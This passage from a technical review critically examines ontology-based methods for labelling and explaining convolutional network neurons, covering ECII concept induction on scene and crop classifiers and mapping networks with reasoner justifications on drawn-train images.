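| 43, central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 11% |

The 10% is an assumption, and it is too low for buildings in most collections of city photographs. If half the images show a building, 55% of the images that activate neuron 0 show one, which is still only slightly better than guessing.

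These figures may make the labels look worse than they are for another reason. The "other" images are those that Google returned for other labels, and many may still contain the concept. Some pictures of roads and cars will include a crosswalk, and every picture of a skyscraper shows a building. The table wrongly counts an activation of neuron 0 on a skyscraper as a false alarm. A program could have prevented some of these errors by looking up the subclasses of Building in the class hierarchy and removing their images from the comparison.

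A harder problem is that neuron 1 may respond to streets in general, since a crosswalk is almost always in a street. The published examples of non-crosswalk images that activated it came from searches such as "central_reservation", "road and car" and "fire_hydrant", and Dalal and colleagues suspect that other parts of the road triggered the neuron. "Street" is also one of the network's ten outputs, and this layer feeds directly into them. "Cross_walk" may have been chosen as the label because it is the tag that best separates streets from bathrooms and kitchens. The study by Sen Sarma and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. Six of its 32 confirmed neurons have the label "snowy_mountain", and snowy mountains were one of the scene types its network had to recognise.

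Comparing crosswalk pictures with a mixture that includes bathroom fittings and saucepans can't show which of the two readings is right. Pictures of streets without crosswalks would help to decide. An intervention would also help, such as painting out the crosswalk in a photograph and measuring how far the activation drops.

### Error margins and groups of neurons

The researchers' own answer to the many false alarms was to measure them at several activation levels and attach the result to each label as its error margin. Dalal and colleagues first did this with the Google images. They then checked the margins on 1,050 ADE20K photographs, for which paid annotators had supplied missing tags. For the crosswalk neuron, these are the shares of images without the label that exceeded each cut-off:

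| Cut-off, as a share of maximum activation | Above 0 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google images | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| ADE20K images | 21.5% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 2.9% |

The researchers predicted that the ADE20K rates would be no higher than the Google rates. When any activation counted, this held for 28 of 33 concepts, and some false-alarm rates fell steeply. The rate for "road" dropped from 44.6% to 8.5%, perhaps partly because the annotators had found roads in images that would otherwise have counted as road-free. At the 40% cut-off, the prediction held for only 18 of the 33, and the ADE20K rate for crosswalks was more than six times the Google rate.

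Dalal and colleagues nevertheless describe the margins as reliable and generalizable, based on significance tests. At the 40% cut-off, they list 21 concepts as confirmed because the two rates differ significantly. But for eight of the 21, including "cross_walk", the ADE20K rate is higher, which is the wrong direction and counts against the margins.

A high cut-off also misses real examples. For neuron 1, 40% of the maximum activation is 4.36, but the median activation for crosswalk pictures in the Mann–Whitney test was only 4.13, so the cut-off would miss at least half of them. If it finds half and 10% of images show a crosswalk, an activation above the cut-off correctly indicates a crosswalk about 78% of the time with the Google false-alarm rate and about 36% of the time with the ADE20K rate. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different sets of images, but it shows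 that the estimated accuracy depends heavily on which images one uses for calibration.

Combining neurons worked better than using one alone. Neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 all have "skyscraper" among their best labels. All four activated together on 80.6% of skyscraper pictures and 13.1% of other Google images, whereas neuron 22 alone activated on 54.9% of the others. On the ADE20K images, the group's false-alarm rate was 3.0%. At that rate, if 10% of images showed skyscrapers, about three in four joint activations would be correct. The researchers expected groups to work better, since a network may well spread its information about a concept over several neurons. Because 64 neurons form about 2⁶⁴ possible groups, too many to search, they combined only neurons with related labels. Skyscrapers are a favourable case, however, because "skyscraper" is one of the ten scene types the network was trained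 to recognise.

*ConceptLens* (Dalal and Hitzler, 2024) describes a demonstration tool that the group built around the error margins. A user uploads a photograph, and the tool shows the detected concepts as a bar chart with an error margin for each. Lower percentages are meant to indicate greater confidence. But as the skyscraper example showed, an error margin is not the chance that a given detection is wrong. A user who sees "crosswalk" with a margin of 1.5% would reasonably conclude that the detection is almost certainly right, although on the figures above it could be wrong more than half the time.

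### The comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), Dalal, Rayan and colleagues first compared ECII with two methods that use no ontology. CLIP-Dissect, a vision-language method, chose labels from the 20,000 most common English words. GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, received object tags from the positive and negative images and had to name what distinguished the positive ones. The prompt included the tags of all the positive images but, to keep it short, those of only one negative image per scene type.

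| | ECII | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for neuron 1 | cross_walk | restaurants | Street Scene |
| Target images that activate neuron 1 | 88.7% | 32.1% | 92.1% |
| Other images that activate neuron 1 | 28.9% | 33.9% | 29.9% |
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Of these, neurons that pass the Mann–Whitney test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different labels among those that pass | 18 | 5 | 14 |
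| Mean accuracy of linear probes for the labels | 91.5% | 91.6% | 87.6% |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that ECII did best because it produced the most distinct confirmed labels. GPT-4, however, produced confirmed labels for more neurons. The more useful count depends on the purpose. GPT-4 gave broad labels such as "Bathroom" and "Living Room" to several neurons each, which does little to distinguish those neurons. But a broad label may be the accurate one in a layer so close to the output. For neuron 1, "Street Scene" and "cross_walk" have nearly identical rates, so the confirmation test gives no reason to prefer either.

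The last row of the table comes from what the group calls concept activation analysis, which trains a probe on all 64 activations for each proposed label. ECII's 69 concepts did about as well as CLIP-Dissect's 22. ECII's concepts did significantly better than GPT-4's 21 with linear probes (p = 0.03) but not with non-linear ones (p = 0.075).

Dalal and colleagues add that ECII's average rises to 96.0% when they keep only its best 22 concepts. That comparison is unfair, because they kept all of CLIP-Dissect's concepts. More interestingly, the probes worked for most of ECII's labels, including many that had failed the test on single neurons. The layer as a whole evidently carries information about these objects, even where the labelled neuron does not reliably respond to them. As with any probe, this does not show whether the network uses the information.

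The group also asked people which explanations they preferred. Participants saw two sets of eight photographs, for example of bakeries and apartment buildings, and two lists of seven concepts. They chose the list that more accurately described the difference between the sets. The study used 45 such pairs of sets. The researchers excluded people who failed more than one attention check, which left 265 participants. Participants preferred lists written by people to ECII's lists 83% of the time and to GPT-4's lists 69% of the time. They preferred GPT-4's lists to ECII's 63% of the time.

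The study suggests that GPT-4's descriptions make more sense to readers than ECII's, but it involved no neurons, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 labels neurons more accurately. For the bakeries, ECII listed objects in the pictures but didn't produce the concept of a bakery. Participants still preferred ECII in about 13 of the 45 comparisons. GPT-4 also made mistakes, such as suggesting "Public Transport" for a set of beauty salons, possibly because the tags for the chairs also contained words such as "tramcar".

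### What the class hierarchy contributes

When the knowledge base K contains only subclass statements, a program can find everything K entails about an image just by following the subclass links upwards from the image's tags, for example from "skyscraper" to "building". Massidda and Bacciu did much the same with WordNet and pixel masks, without a description logic reasoner.

In principle, this lets ECII find a label that no annotator wrote, such as "furniture" for a neuron that responds to chairs, beds and tables. In practice, the hierarchy's two million classes serve mainly as a vocabulary, and labels like "soap dispenser", "saucepan" and "night table" resemble the tags. In the group's first version, the 50 best expressions for neuron 5 reduced to 15 words, including "chair", "lamp", "table" and "window", and none was more general than the name of a visible thing. This may be partly because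 "furniture" also fits many of the negative images in a collection full of bedrooms and living rooms, so it scores worse than a narrower class.

The logical form of the labels doesn't reliably match how the researchers interpreted them. One early expression, ∃imageContains.(Table ⊓ Bed), literally describes images that contain a single object that is both a table and a bed. The researchers took it to mean that the image contains a table and a bed, which in description logic would be ∃imageContains.Table ⊓ ∃imageContains.Bed. For labels such as "footboard, chain", they searched Google for both words together, so the test images followed the informal reading.

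ECII failed to reach "bakery" because a bakery contains bread, but bread is not a kind of bakery, so no chain of subclass links leads from one to the other. The same is true of crosswalks and street scenes. The toy ontology introduced earlier allowed a street scene to be inferred from a crosswalk and a skyscraper because it had axioms about what such scenes contain, but the Wikipedia hierarchy in K has no such axioms. GPT-4 could infer scenes from objects because it had learned such associations from text.

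Dalal and colleagues defend the use of logic by arguing that ECII is a "white-box" method whose every explanation can be traced to reasoning steps, and they recommend it where provable correctness matters. But ECII's proofs only concern whether an image with certain tags belongs to a certain class. The claim that neuron 1 stands for crosswalks is statistical. The evidence for it comes from the Google images and would be no stronger or weaker if GPT-4 had proposed the label.

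Their argument about vocabulary is more persuasive. An ontology lets its users choose the candidate concepts, so a hospital could supply terms such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) that a list of common English words would lack. How much the ontology's size and focus affect the labels is an open question that the researchers leave to future work. Running ECII without the hierarchy would be an obvious first experiment.

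*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) comes close to that experiment in another field. It applies the procedure to networks that classify music by genre or instrument, using DL-Learner and an ontology that contains only recordings and tags, with no subclass links. The search still produces a candidate label for each neuron from one or more acoustic tags, and the study then checks these labels on held-out recordings. Without subclass links, the reasoner can infer only which recordings carry which tags, so the labels closely resemble Mu and Andreas's formulas.

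A richer knowledge base might make more use of the reasoner, but more axioms about objects would help only if neurons respond to objects. The 2023 paper raised the possibility that they respond to lines, round shapes, contrast or colour, some of which are better expressed as numbers than as tags. Earlier uses of concept induction on neurons also relied on object tags for whole images and covered only the last hidden layer. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, the study of crop classifiers, identifies both as weaknesses and tries to remove them.

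## Labelling neurons by measured image properties in crop classifiers

A network trained to recognise crop diseases or weeds may base its answers on the soil, the lighting or the camera rather than on the plant. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, tested for this with eight collections of plant images and four types of convolutional network. They trained each network on whole images, then cut five patches, each 20 pixels square, from the corners and centre of every test image. They enlarged the patches to the network's input size and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. Most patches show background, although a centre patch may include part of a leaf.

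On OpenSprayer, a collection of weed images from a spraying platform, average accuracy fell from 93.4% on whole images to 70.2% on patches, still well above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. On Oxford 102, a collection of images of flower species, it fell from 86.2% to 1.7%, close to chance.

Unequal class sizes can also produce high patch accuracy, even if the background contains no information about the class. On WeedCrop, which involves telling crops from weeds, patch accuracy was 91.1%, almost as high as on whole images. But when Dalal and colleagues tested equal numbers from each class, two of the four networks scored about 50%, and their other scores match those of a network that predicts the same class for every patch. The other two networks scored above chance, as did all four on OpenSprayer.

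In a follow-up published in November 2026, Dalal and colleagues used concept induction to investigate what a network's hidden layers respond to, which accuracy on patches does not show. They described each patch by measurements of its appearance because object tags, which had worked for the scene classifier, are of little use for a patch of bare soil.

### From measurements to class expressions

The follow-up covers five of the eight collections and uses the same patch positions and network types. In each network, the researchers examined a middle layer, a later one they call "mid-deep", and a deep layer. They treated each filter as a neuron and averaged its activations over the patch. From each layer they kept 50 neurons whose activations varied widely and correlated with the network's confidence in its answer.

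A program called UDAT supplied 338 measurements per patch, grouped into 13 families. UDAT builds on an earlier program for biological images, which Shamir, Orlov and colleagues (2008), in *Wndchrm*, describe in detail. Four of the families are:

- edge statistics, which record how sharply and in which directions brightness changes
- Gabor filters, which respond to stripe-like patterns at seven frequencies, from broad to fine
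- Tamura features, which measure coarseness, contrast and how strongly a texture runs in one direction
- Haralick features, which summarise a table of how often two grey levels occur a given distance apart (*Scaling of Haralick features with image bit depth* explains the construction)

To make these numbers usable in class expressions, Dalal and colleagues divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made each interval a class in an OWL ontology. In their example, one Gabor measurement of a patch is 0.1225, which falls in the interval from 0.105 to 0.150. The knowledge graph links the patch to this value and records the value's interval. The paper reports no individual expression that DL-Learner returned, but the ontology determines what one would look like. With a shortened class name, it could be:

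Image ⊓ ∃hasGaborFilters_Bin2.Range_0.105_to_0.150

This describes images whose "Bin2" measurement, presumably the response at the third of the seven frequencies, is between 0.105 and 0.150. Such a patch has a certain amount of striping of a certain fineness.

For each neuron and family, the researchers chose positive and negative examples with the same 80% and 20% cut-offs as for the scene classifier, but left out patches that did not activate the neuron. They gave DL-Learner 60 seconds to search for expressions that separated the two sets, and kept the best one.

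The ontology's subclass axioms contribute very little to this search. They make each interval a subclass of a broader class for the whole measurement. But every patch has a value for every measurement, so an expression that uses the broader class fits all patches and cannot separate them.

Measurements avoid the problem of missing object tags. A measured value in one interval is outside the others, so DL-Learner could safely treat unstated facts as false.

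### Two tests on held-out patches

Dalal and colleagues chose neurons and expressions using 70% of the patches and tested them on the other 30%. For each expression, they compared the neuron's activations between held-out patches that fit the expression and those that didn't.

The Mann–Whitney U test compares every patch in one group with every patch in the other. Suppose three patches that fit the expression activate a neuron at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four others activate it at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 patch exceeds all four of the others, the 0.6 patch exceeds three, and the 0.3 patch exceeds two, so U is 9 out of 12 comparisons. If the expression were unrelated to the neuron's activation, U would be 9 or more in 7 of the 35 equally likely orderings. This gives p = 0.2, which is weak evidence that the two are related.

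With thousands of patches, even a tiny difference can have a very small p-value. The researchers therefore also calculated Cliff's delta, which measures the size of the difference:

δ = (comparisons where the fitting patch is higher − comparisons where it is lower) / all comparisons

In the example, δ = (9 − 3)/12 = 0.5. δ ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither group tends to have higher activations. A label counted as validated if p was below 0.05 and δ was at least 0.33. Without ties, a δ of 0.33 means the fitting patch has the higher activation in about two out of three comparisons.

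The study began with 105,000 pairs of a neuron and a family of measurements. DL-Learner found an expression for 77,027 of them, and the study tested 48,013 of these expressions. The other expressions were too general (such as "Thing", which covers everything), could not be converted into measurement ranges, or left fewer than three held-out patches in one group. Of the pairs tested, 13,164 (27.4%) passed both tests. One neuron can appear in several pairs, so this is not the share of neurons with a validated label.

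Of the 48,013 pairs, 22,332 passed the Mann–Whitney test at p < 0.05. Only about 2,400 would pass if no expression were connected with its neuron, so chance can't explain most of these results. But the paper gives only totals, so readers cannot judge whether any particular label makes sense, as they could with "cross_walk".

### Middle and deep layers

On average, 40.2% of the tested pairs were validated in middle layers, 26.9% in mid-deep layers and 12.0% in deep layers. Part of this decline comes from the choice of measurements. The researchers used Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, to choose which families of measurements to test at which layers, based on what such layers are generally thought to represent. As a result, they tested the two most successful families only in middle layers.

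| Family | Middle | Mid-deep | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge statistics | 64.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Gabor filters | 60.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Tamura texture | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier (spatial frequencies) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| Brightness moments | 17.5% | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Object statistics | not tested | not tested | 8.5% |

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the high rates for edge and Gabor measurements from the effect of depth. They also list Haralick features as a limitation, because only 138 pairs, all from one collection and one patch position, were tested. However, three families in the table with a rate at every depth did worse in deeper layers, so the decline is not only due to which families were tested at each depth. A fourth, brightness histograms at several resolutions, stayed between 3.3% and 6.0% across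 depths.

Two studies suggest that deep layers can still retain texture, perhaps spread over many neurons, in forms that a range of values for one neuron would miss. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many neurons at each stage of a ResNet-50 encode texture by comparing activations for pairs of different images that shared an artificial texture. The estimated share fell only from 42.2% in the first stage to 33.8% in the last. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a probe that identified an image's texture from a ResNet-50's last convolutional output with 80.9% accuracy, where chance was 6.25%. Both studies examined networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and neither used small background patches.

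The trend can reverse with a different vocabulary. When Bau and colleagues labelled AlexNet's filters with named concepts, people accepted more of the labels in the last convolutional layer than in the first. Colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers, and detectors of objects and their parts appeared in later ones. A deep neuron in a crop classifier might respond to a diseased leaf, which UDAT has no measurement for. The patches also mostly exclude leaves, so such a neuron would have little to respond to. The low rates in deep layers could therefore reflect the networks, the vocabulary or the patches, and the study's design does not separate these explanations. Labelling the same neurons with both vocabularies, using whole images as well as patches, would help to separate them.

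Texture also may not be the right focus. Dalal and colleagues partly justify their choice of measurements by citing earlier evidence that ImageNet networks rely strongly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that evidence in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They removed one kind of information at a time from photographs. A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small tiles of the image, which destroys local shapes. Edge statistics record how many edges a patch has and which way they run, but not the shape they form. Zernike moments describe shape more directly, but DL-Learner returned only "Thing" for them.

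The omission of colour is more surprising, because the patch study by Dalal and colleagues mentions soil colour as a cue that networks might use. The follow-up study had colour histograms available but did not test them, because Claude Sonnet assigned them to early layers, which the study did not examine.

### Background bias and validated labels

Dalal and colleagues found no tendency for networks that do well on background patches to have more neurons with validated labels. In the table below, "above chance" is a collection's average patch accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from their counts, includes combinations that were never tested.

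| Collection | Above chance | Validated, of pairs tested | Validated, of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% | 7.8% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| Cassava (leaf diseases) | 13.6 | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| Sugarcane (leaf diseases) | 7.8 | 40.5% | 19.3% |
| Oxford 102 (flowers) | 0.7 | 28.0% | 14.8% |

Sugarcane, with moderate background bias, has the highest validation rate, and Cassava, which the researchers class as highly biased, has the lowest. They conclude that background bias and validation rate capture different aspects of a network. That is plausible, but five collections are too few to rule out a relationship, and neither measure is very reliable. The bias figures were calculated before correcting for unequal classes, so WeedCrop ranks first for bias even though two of its networks apparently gave the same answer for every patch.

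The validation rates also depend on the number of images, which is 21,397 for Cassava and 2,822 for WeedCrop. In Cassava, 6,046 pairs passed the Mann–Whitney test, but only 2,164 of them also had a large enough delta. In WeedCrop, 1,642 pairs passed the test and all but one had a large enough delta, probably because a difference has to be large to reach significance with so few patches. If only the Mann–Whitney test were required, Cassava's rate would be 53.7%, almost equal to Sugarcane's 54.8%. WeedCrop's rate leaves out many expressions that fitted too few or too many patches to be tested. If those are counted as failures, WeedCrop has the lowest rate instead of Cassava.

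A neuron can respond to texture whether or not texture helps to identify the plant, which is a more basic reason not to expect a match. All the networks in the patch study started from weights learned on ImageNet, and many middle-layer neurons may have responded to edges and stripes before any training on crop images. Applying the procedure to the original ImageNet networks would show how many of the validated labels are related to crops.

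### Measurements in place of object names

Measurements require no annotators and apply to any patch, even one with nothing nameable in it. They also let researchers study middle layers, where neurons may respond to patterns that have no everyday name. But "a Gabor response between 0.105 and 0.150" is much harder to understand than "crosswalk", and a farmer can't tell from it whether the network relies on gravel, dry soil or blades of grass. An interval from one ontology also may not apply in another, because its limits depend on the smallest and largest values at one patch position in one collection. Axioms connecting combinations of measurements to named materials could make the labels easier to read and would let the reasoner draw useful inferences.

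Measurements also make it possible to do without intervals and logic. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, studied a network that detects tumours in images of breast lymph nodes. They measured properties of cell nuclei, such as their area and Haralick contrast. Using linear regression, they found the direction v in a layer's activations h along which each measurement increases. They then calculated how the network's output f changes with a small step in that direction:

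S = ∂f/∂h · v

Moving the activations towards higher contrast tended to raise the predicted probability of a tumour, while moving them towards higher correlation, another Haralick feature, lowered it. This method preserves the order of the measurements, which is lost when they are split into separate interval classes, and it can find information spread over many neurons. It also connects the measured property to the output, but only through the effect of a very small change in the activations.

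Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the associations they found between neurons and image properties in the crop study do not establish which properties influence a classification. They propose changing or removing properties in future experiments. For example, researchers could smooth the soil in a photograph without altering the plant and check whether the prediction changes.

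## Reading ontology concepts from activations and proving the output from them

Manuel de Sousa Ribeiro and João Leite of NOVA University Lisbon built a system that uses a reasoner to explain why a classifier gave a particular output. For each image, small probes read concepts from the classifier's activations, and the reasoner tries to prove the output from those concepts and the axioms of an ontology. The neuron-labelling studies used class hierarchies and intervals to name components, but no reasoner used those names to explain a network's outputs.

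### Drawn trains and their ontology

In their 2021 paper, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used XTRAINS, a collection of artificial images that each show a simple drawing of a train over a fragment of a photograph. The trains differ in the number, size and shape of their wagons and wheels, and in the geometric shapes inside the wagons. A wagon containing a circle counts as a passenger car, and one containing other shapes counts as a freight wagon. A reinforced car has two lines on each wall.

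The researchers trained three convolutional networks, A, B and C, each to detect whether a train belongs to one type. Each network learned from 25,000 images and classified about 99% of 10,000 test images correctly.

The ontology defines the types in terms of the trains' parts. In the axioms below, ≡ means that two classes have the same members, and ≥ 2 has.C is the class of things that have at least two Cs:

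- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
- (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain
- (≥ 2 has.LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊑ LongTrain
- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain
- ∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain

During training, the networks received only the images and their type labels, not the axioms or any labels for freight trains. So if network B represents freight trains, it learned to do so because this helped it recognise type B.

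### Mapping networks and relevant concepts

Each mapping network reads one concept from about 10,500 activations per image, taken from the main network's last, fully connected layers. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried a single neuron, which is the linear probe described earlier, and a network with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons, which can also combine activations in non-linear ways. They trained each mapping network on 800 labelled images, used 200 more to choose the best version, and tested it on another 1,000. The sets were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

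They expected to find only concepts that matter to the network's task, and they used the ontology to define which ones those are. Concept C₁ is relevant to concept C₂, given a TBox T, if there is some ABox A of simple facts and negated simple facts for which three conditions hold, where x is a new individual:

1. (T, A) ⊭ C₂(x): the facts in A don't already prove that x is a C₂.
2. (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊨ C₂(x): adding the fact that x is a C₁ completes the proof.
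3. (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊭ ⊥: the added fact doesn't contradict the rest.

Without the third condition, every concept that can cause a contradiction would be relevant to everything, because any conclusion follows from contradictory statements.

FreightTrain is relevant to TypeB, as we can show if A is the single fact LongTrain(x). A does not prove TypeB(x), since a long train may carry neither freight nor passengers. If we add FreightTrain(x), then x is a long freight train by the axiom for LongFreightTrain, and therefore type B by the axiom for TypeB. The ontology allows a train to be both long and a freight train, so all three conditions hold.

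As written, the definition covers only concepts whose presence helps to prove an output. A train with a freight wagon is not empty, which counts against type A, and under the published axioms the wagon's presence cannot help to prove type A. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite still treat "has a freight wagon" as relevant to network A, so they seem to have applied a broader idea of relevance than the one they defined.

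They trained mapping networks for 11 concepts on each main network. The mapping networks typically read relevant concepts most accurately and irrelevant ones least accurately. For example, the mapping networks read "has a reinforced car" better from network A, where it is relevant, than from B or C. "Has an open-roof car" is irrelevant to all three types, and the mapping networks could not read it reliably from any network.

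There were exceptions. "Has a long wagon" is relevant to type B but was harder to read from network B, perhaps because the network can use whether the train is a long train or a passenger train instead. "Long train" is irrelevant to type C but was readable from network C. The researchers attribute this to the data, in which most type C trains happen to be long.

They also compared the mapping networks with convolutional networks trained to recognise the same concepts directly from the images. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially with few labelled examples. The concepts are therefore easier to read from the main network's activations than from the pixels, as one would expect if the main network had already done some of the processing needed to recognise them.

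### Finding a small set of activations

Reading 10,500 activations is feasible for a small network but not for a large one, so de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite designed a search called Input Reduce. It starts at the output layer and works back towards the input:

1. Combine all the neurons in the current layer with the best set found so far.
2. Train a mapping network on this set and measure its accuracy on the validation images.
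3. Rank the neurons by how much the mapping network depends on them, remove the lowest 20%, and train again.
4. Remember the most accurate set found, preferring the smaller of two equally accurate ones.
5. Move to the previous layer once several removals in a row bring no improvement, and stop when a whole layer brings none.

The search does not guarantee the best possible set, but in the tests it kept only about 5% of the activations on average, with similar accuracy. The average hides a wide range:

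| Main network and concept | Accuracy with all activations | Accuracy after Input Reduce | Activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, war train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 of 10,480 |
| A, empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 of 10,480 |
| B, freight train | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 of 10,464 |
| B, has a freight wagon | 96.8% | 96.3% | 2,374 of 10,464 |
| C, mixed train | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 of 10,608 |

For six of the 12 concepts, the mapping networks needed no more than 14 activations, while for the other six they needed between 453 and 2,374. War trains and empty trains are the two kinds of type A train, so it is not surprising that a few neurons close to network A's output separate them. Freight wagons are several steps away from the answer in the ontology, and detecting them took hundreds or thousands of activations.

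### From probe outputs to a proof

Each mapping network's answer becomes an assertion about the image, or a negated assertion if the answer is no. The reasoner combines these assertions with the ontology and looks for justifications, the minimal sets of statements that entail the network's output.

In the paper's worked example, network B correctly classifies an image, i₁, as type B. From the ontology and this answer alone, one can infer only that the train is a passenger train or a long freight train. The mapping networks report a long train, a freight train and no passenger train, which gives three assertions:

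LongTrain(i₁), FreightTrain(i₁), ¬PassengerTrain(i₁)

The reasoner can now prove TypeB(i₁), and the justification has four lines:

1. LongTrain(i₁), from a mapping network.
2. FreightTrain(i₁), from a mapping network.
3. LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain. With lines 1 and 2, this makes i₁ a long freight train.
4. TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain. With the previous result, this makes i₁ type B.

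If any line is removed, the proof fails. The assertion ¬PassengerTrain(i₁) is not in the justification because the proof works without it.

A simple program can find one justification by starting with every axiom and assertion and deleting them one at a time. After each deletion, it uses the reasoner to check whether the conclusion still follows, and restores the statement if it does not. The remaining statements form a minimal set. To find a different justification, the program can leave out one statement from the first and repeat the process. An image can have several justifications, for example if the train is both a passenger train and a long freight train.

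De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for justifications for 1,000 images per network, using the mapping networks from Input Reduce:

| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A justification counts as correct if the mapping networks were right about every concept it uses. For about one in seven images, network A's output had at least one correct and at least one incorrect justification, and a user would have no way to tell which were correct.

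All the images showed trains of the type the network was trained to recognise, so the figures do not cover explanations of why a train is *not* type B. The ontology does allow such proofs. Every type B train is a passenger train or a long freight train, so a train cannot be type B if the mapping networks detect neither a passenger train nor a long train.

Misread concepts can also contradict each other. If one mapping network reports an empty train, another reports a freight wagon, and the ontology rules out this combination, the reasoner could prove any statement. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite mention several known remedies, such as removing as few assertions as possible to make the rest consistent, but did not test them.

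### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

Mapping networks face the same main objection as probes, which is that they can read a concept that the network under study does not use. Lee and colleagues attribute this problem to probes being trained separately from the network they examine. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) examines the related assumption that an accurate probe must have found a direction that faithfully represents its concept. For example, a probe for freight trains might respond to something that tends to accompany freight.

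De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite checked what the mapping networks respond to by moving a grey square across an image and recording, as a map, how a mapping network's output changed. The output for "has a passenger car" fell when the square covered the passenger car. In a picture with two long wagons, the output for "has a long wagon" fell only when the square partly covered both. They made 1,200 of these maps, using 12 mapping networks and 100 images, and judged that the map made sense for the concept in 94% of images.

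This is good evidence that the mapping networks respond to the right parts of the drawings, although the people who built the system also judged the maps. The test doesn't show that the main network uses the concept, because it measures only how the mapping network's output changes.

Comparing relevant and irrelevant concepts is more helpful. If a mapping network could work out any concept from the activations by itself, it should have found open-roof cars as easily as reinforced cars. It did not, so the main networks appear to keep information that suits their task and lose much of the rest. However, network C kept information about long trains that the ontology's definition of type C does not require, so reading a concept from the activations doesn't prove that the concept is needed.

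Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, independently developed a similar probe and used it on a network that predicts which chess piece a player will move. Allen notes that activations can logically entail a concept without representing it explicitly. For example, if a network encodes an agent's whole environment, a powerful enough probe could compute which paths are open to the agent, even if the network never computes those paths itself.

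Unequal classes make Allen's accuracy figures hard to interpret, as they did for the WeedCrop networks. A linear probe for whether White had the stronger set of pieces was 77% accurate, but White had the stronger set in 76% of positions, so always answering yes would have been almost as accurate.

In the train experiments, even perfect mapping networks would not show that the main networks reason as the ontology does. The ontology contains the rules that determine each train's type, and the main networks are about 99% accurate, so their answers will match the ontology's on nearly every image, however they reach them. If the mapping networks describe a train correctly, the reasoner can prove its type even if the main network relied on a shortcut. The figures of 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% therefore mainly measure how well the mapping networks describe the images.

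De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that the justifications do not necessarily represent how the networks reach their outputs, and call them "plausible and understandable justifications for how they might have achieved their results". They compare this to people who make a choice and find reasons for it only when someone asks. They also point out that a person can explain the same geometric fact in Cartesian or polar coordinates, and that both explanations are meaningful even if neither matches how the person originally understood it. The coordinate comparison defends the choice of vocabulary but does not answer the objection, because both coordinate systems describe the same fact, while a justification about freight wagons would be wrong if the network had based its output on something else.

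### Inducing a theory from the probes

The first system needs an ontology that already defines the network's outputs. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, replaced these definitions with rules learned from the network. Fulde (2023) describes the procedure in detail in a critical review with the same title. Mapping networks first read a set of concepts from the main network's activations on 3,000 images, and the researchers discard any concept whose mapping network is less than 90% accurate. The images that the main network classifies as type B become positive examples, and the others become negative ones. DL-Learner then searches for a class expression that separates the two groups, with a bias toward short expressions.

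This is the concept induction used to label neurons in the scene classifier, but here the examples come from the network's output and the facts about each image come from its activations. The result is a theory of the whole classifier, where the first system gave a proof for each image. With 11 concepts to choose from, the most common results were:

- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain
- TypeB ≡ (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain)
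- TypeC ≡ MixedTrain ⊔ RuralTrain

The first and third are the ontology's own definitions. The second also requires that a passenger train not be empty, which makes no difference to the drawn trains because a passenger train has circles in its wagons.

Ferreira and colleagues measured each theory's fidelity, the share of 1,000 test images on which it gave the same answer as the network when applied to the mapping networks' readings. They also varied the vocabulary. Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, a set of slides from 2022, give these averages:

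| Network | All 11 concepts | Only kinds of train | Only kinds of wagon | Five unsuitable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | 99.8% | 94.6% | 50.2% |
| B | 98.7% | 98.8% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| C | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 76.8% |

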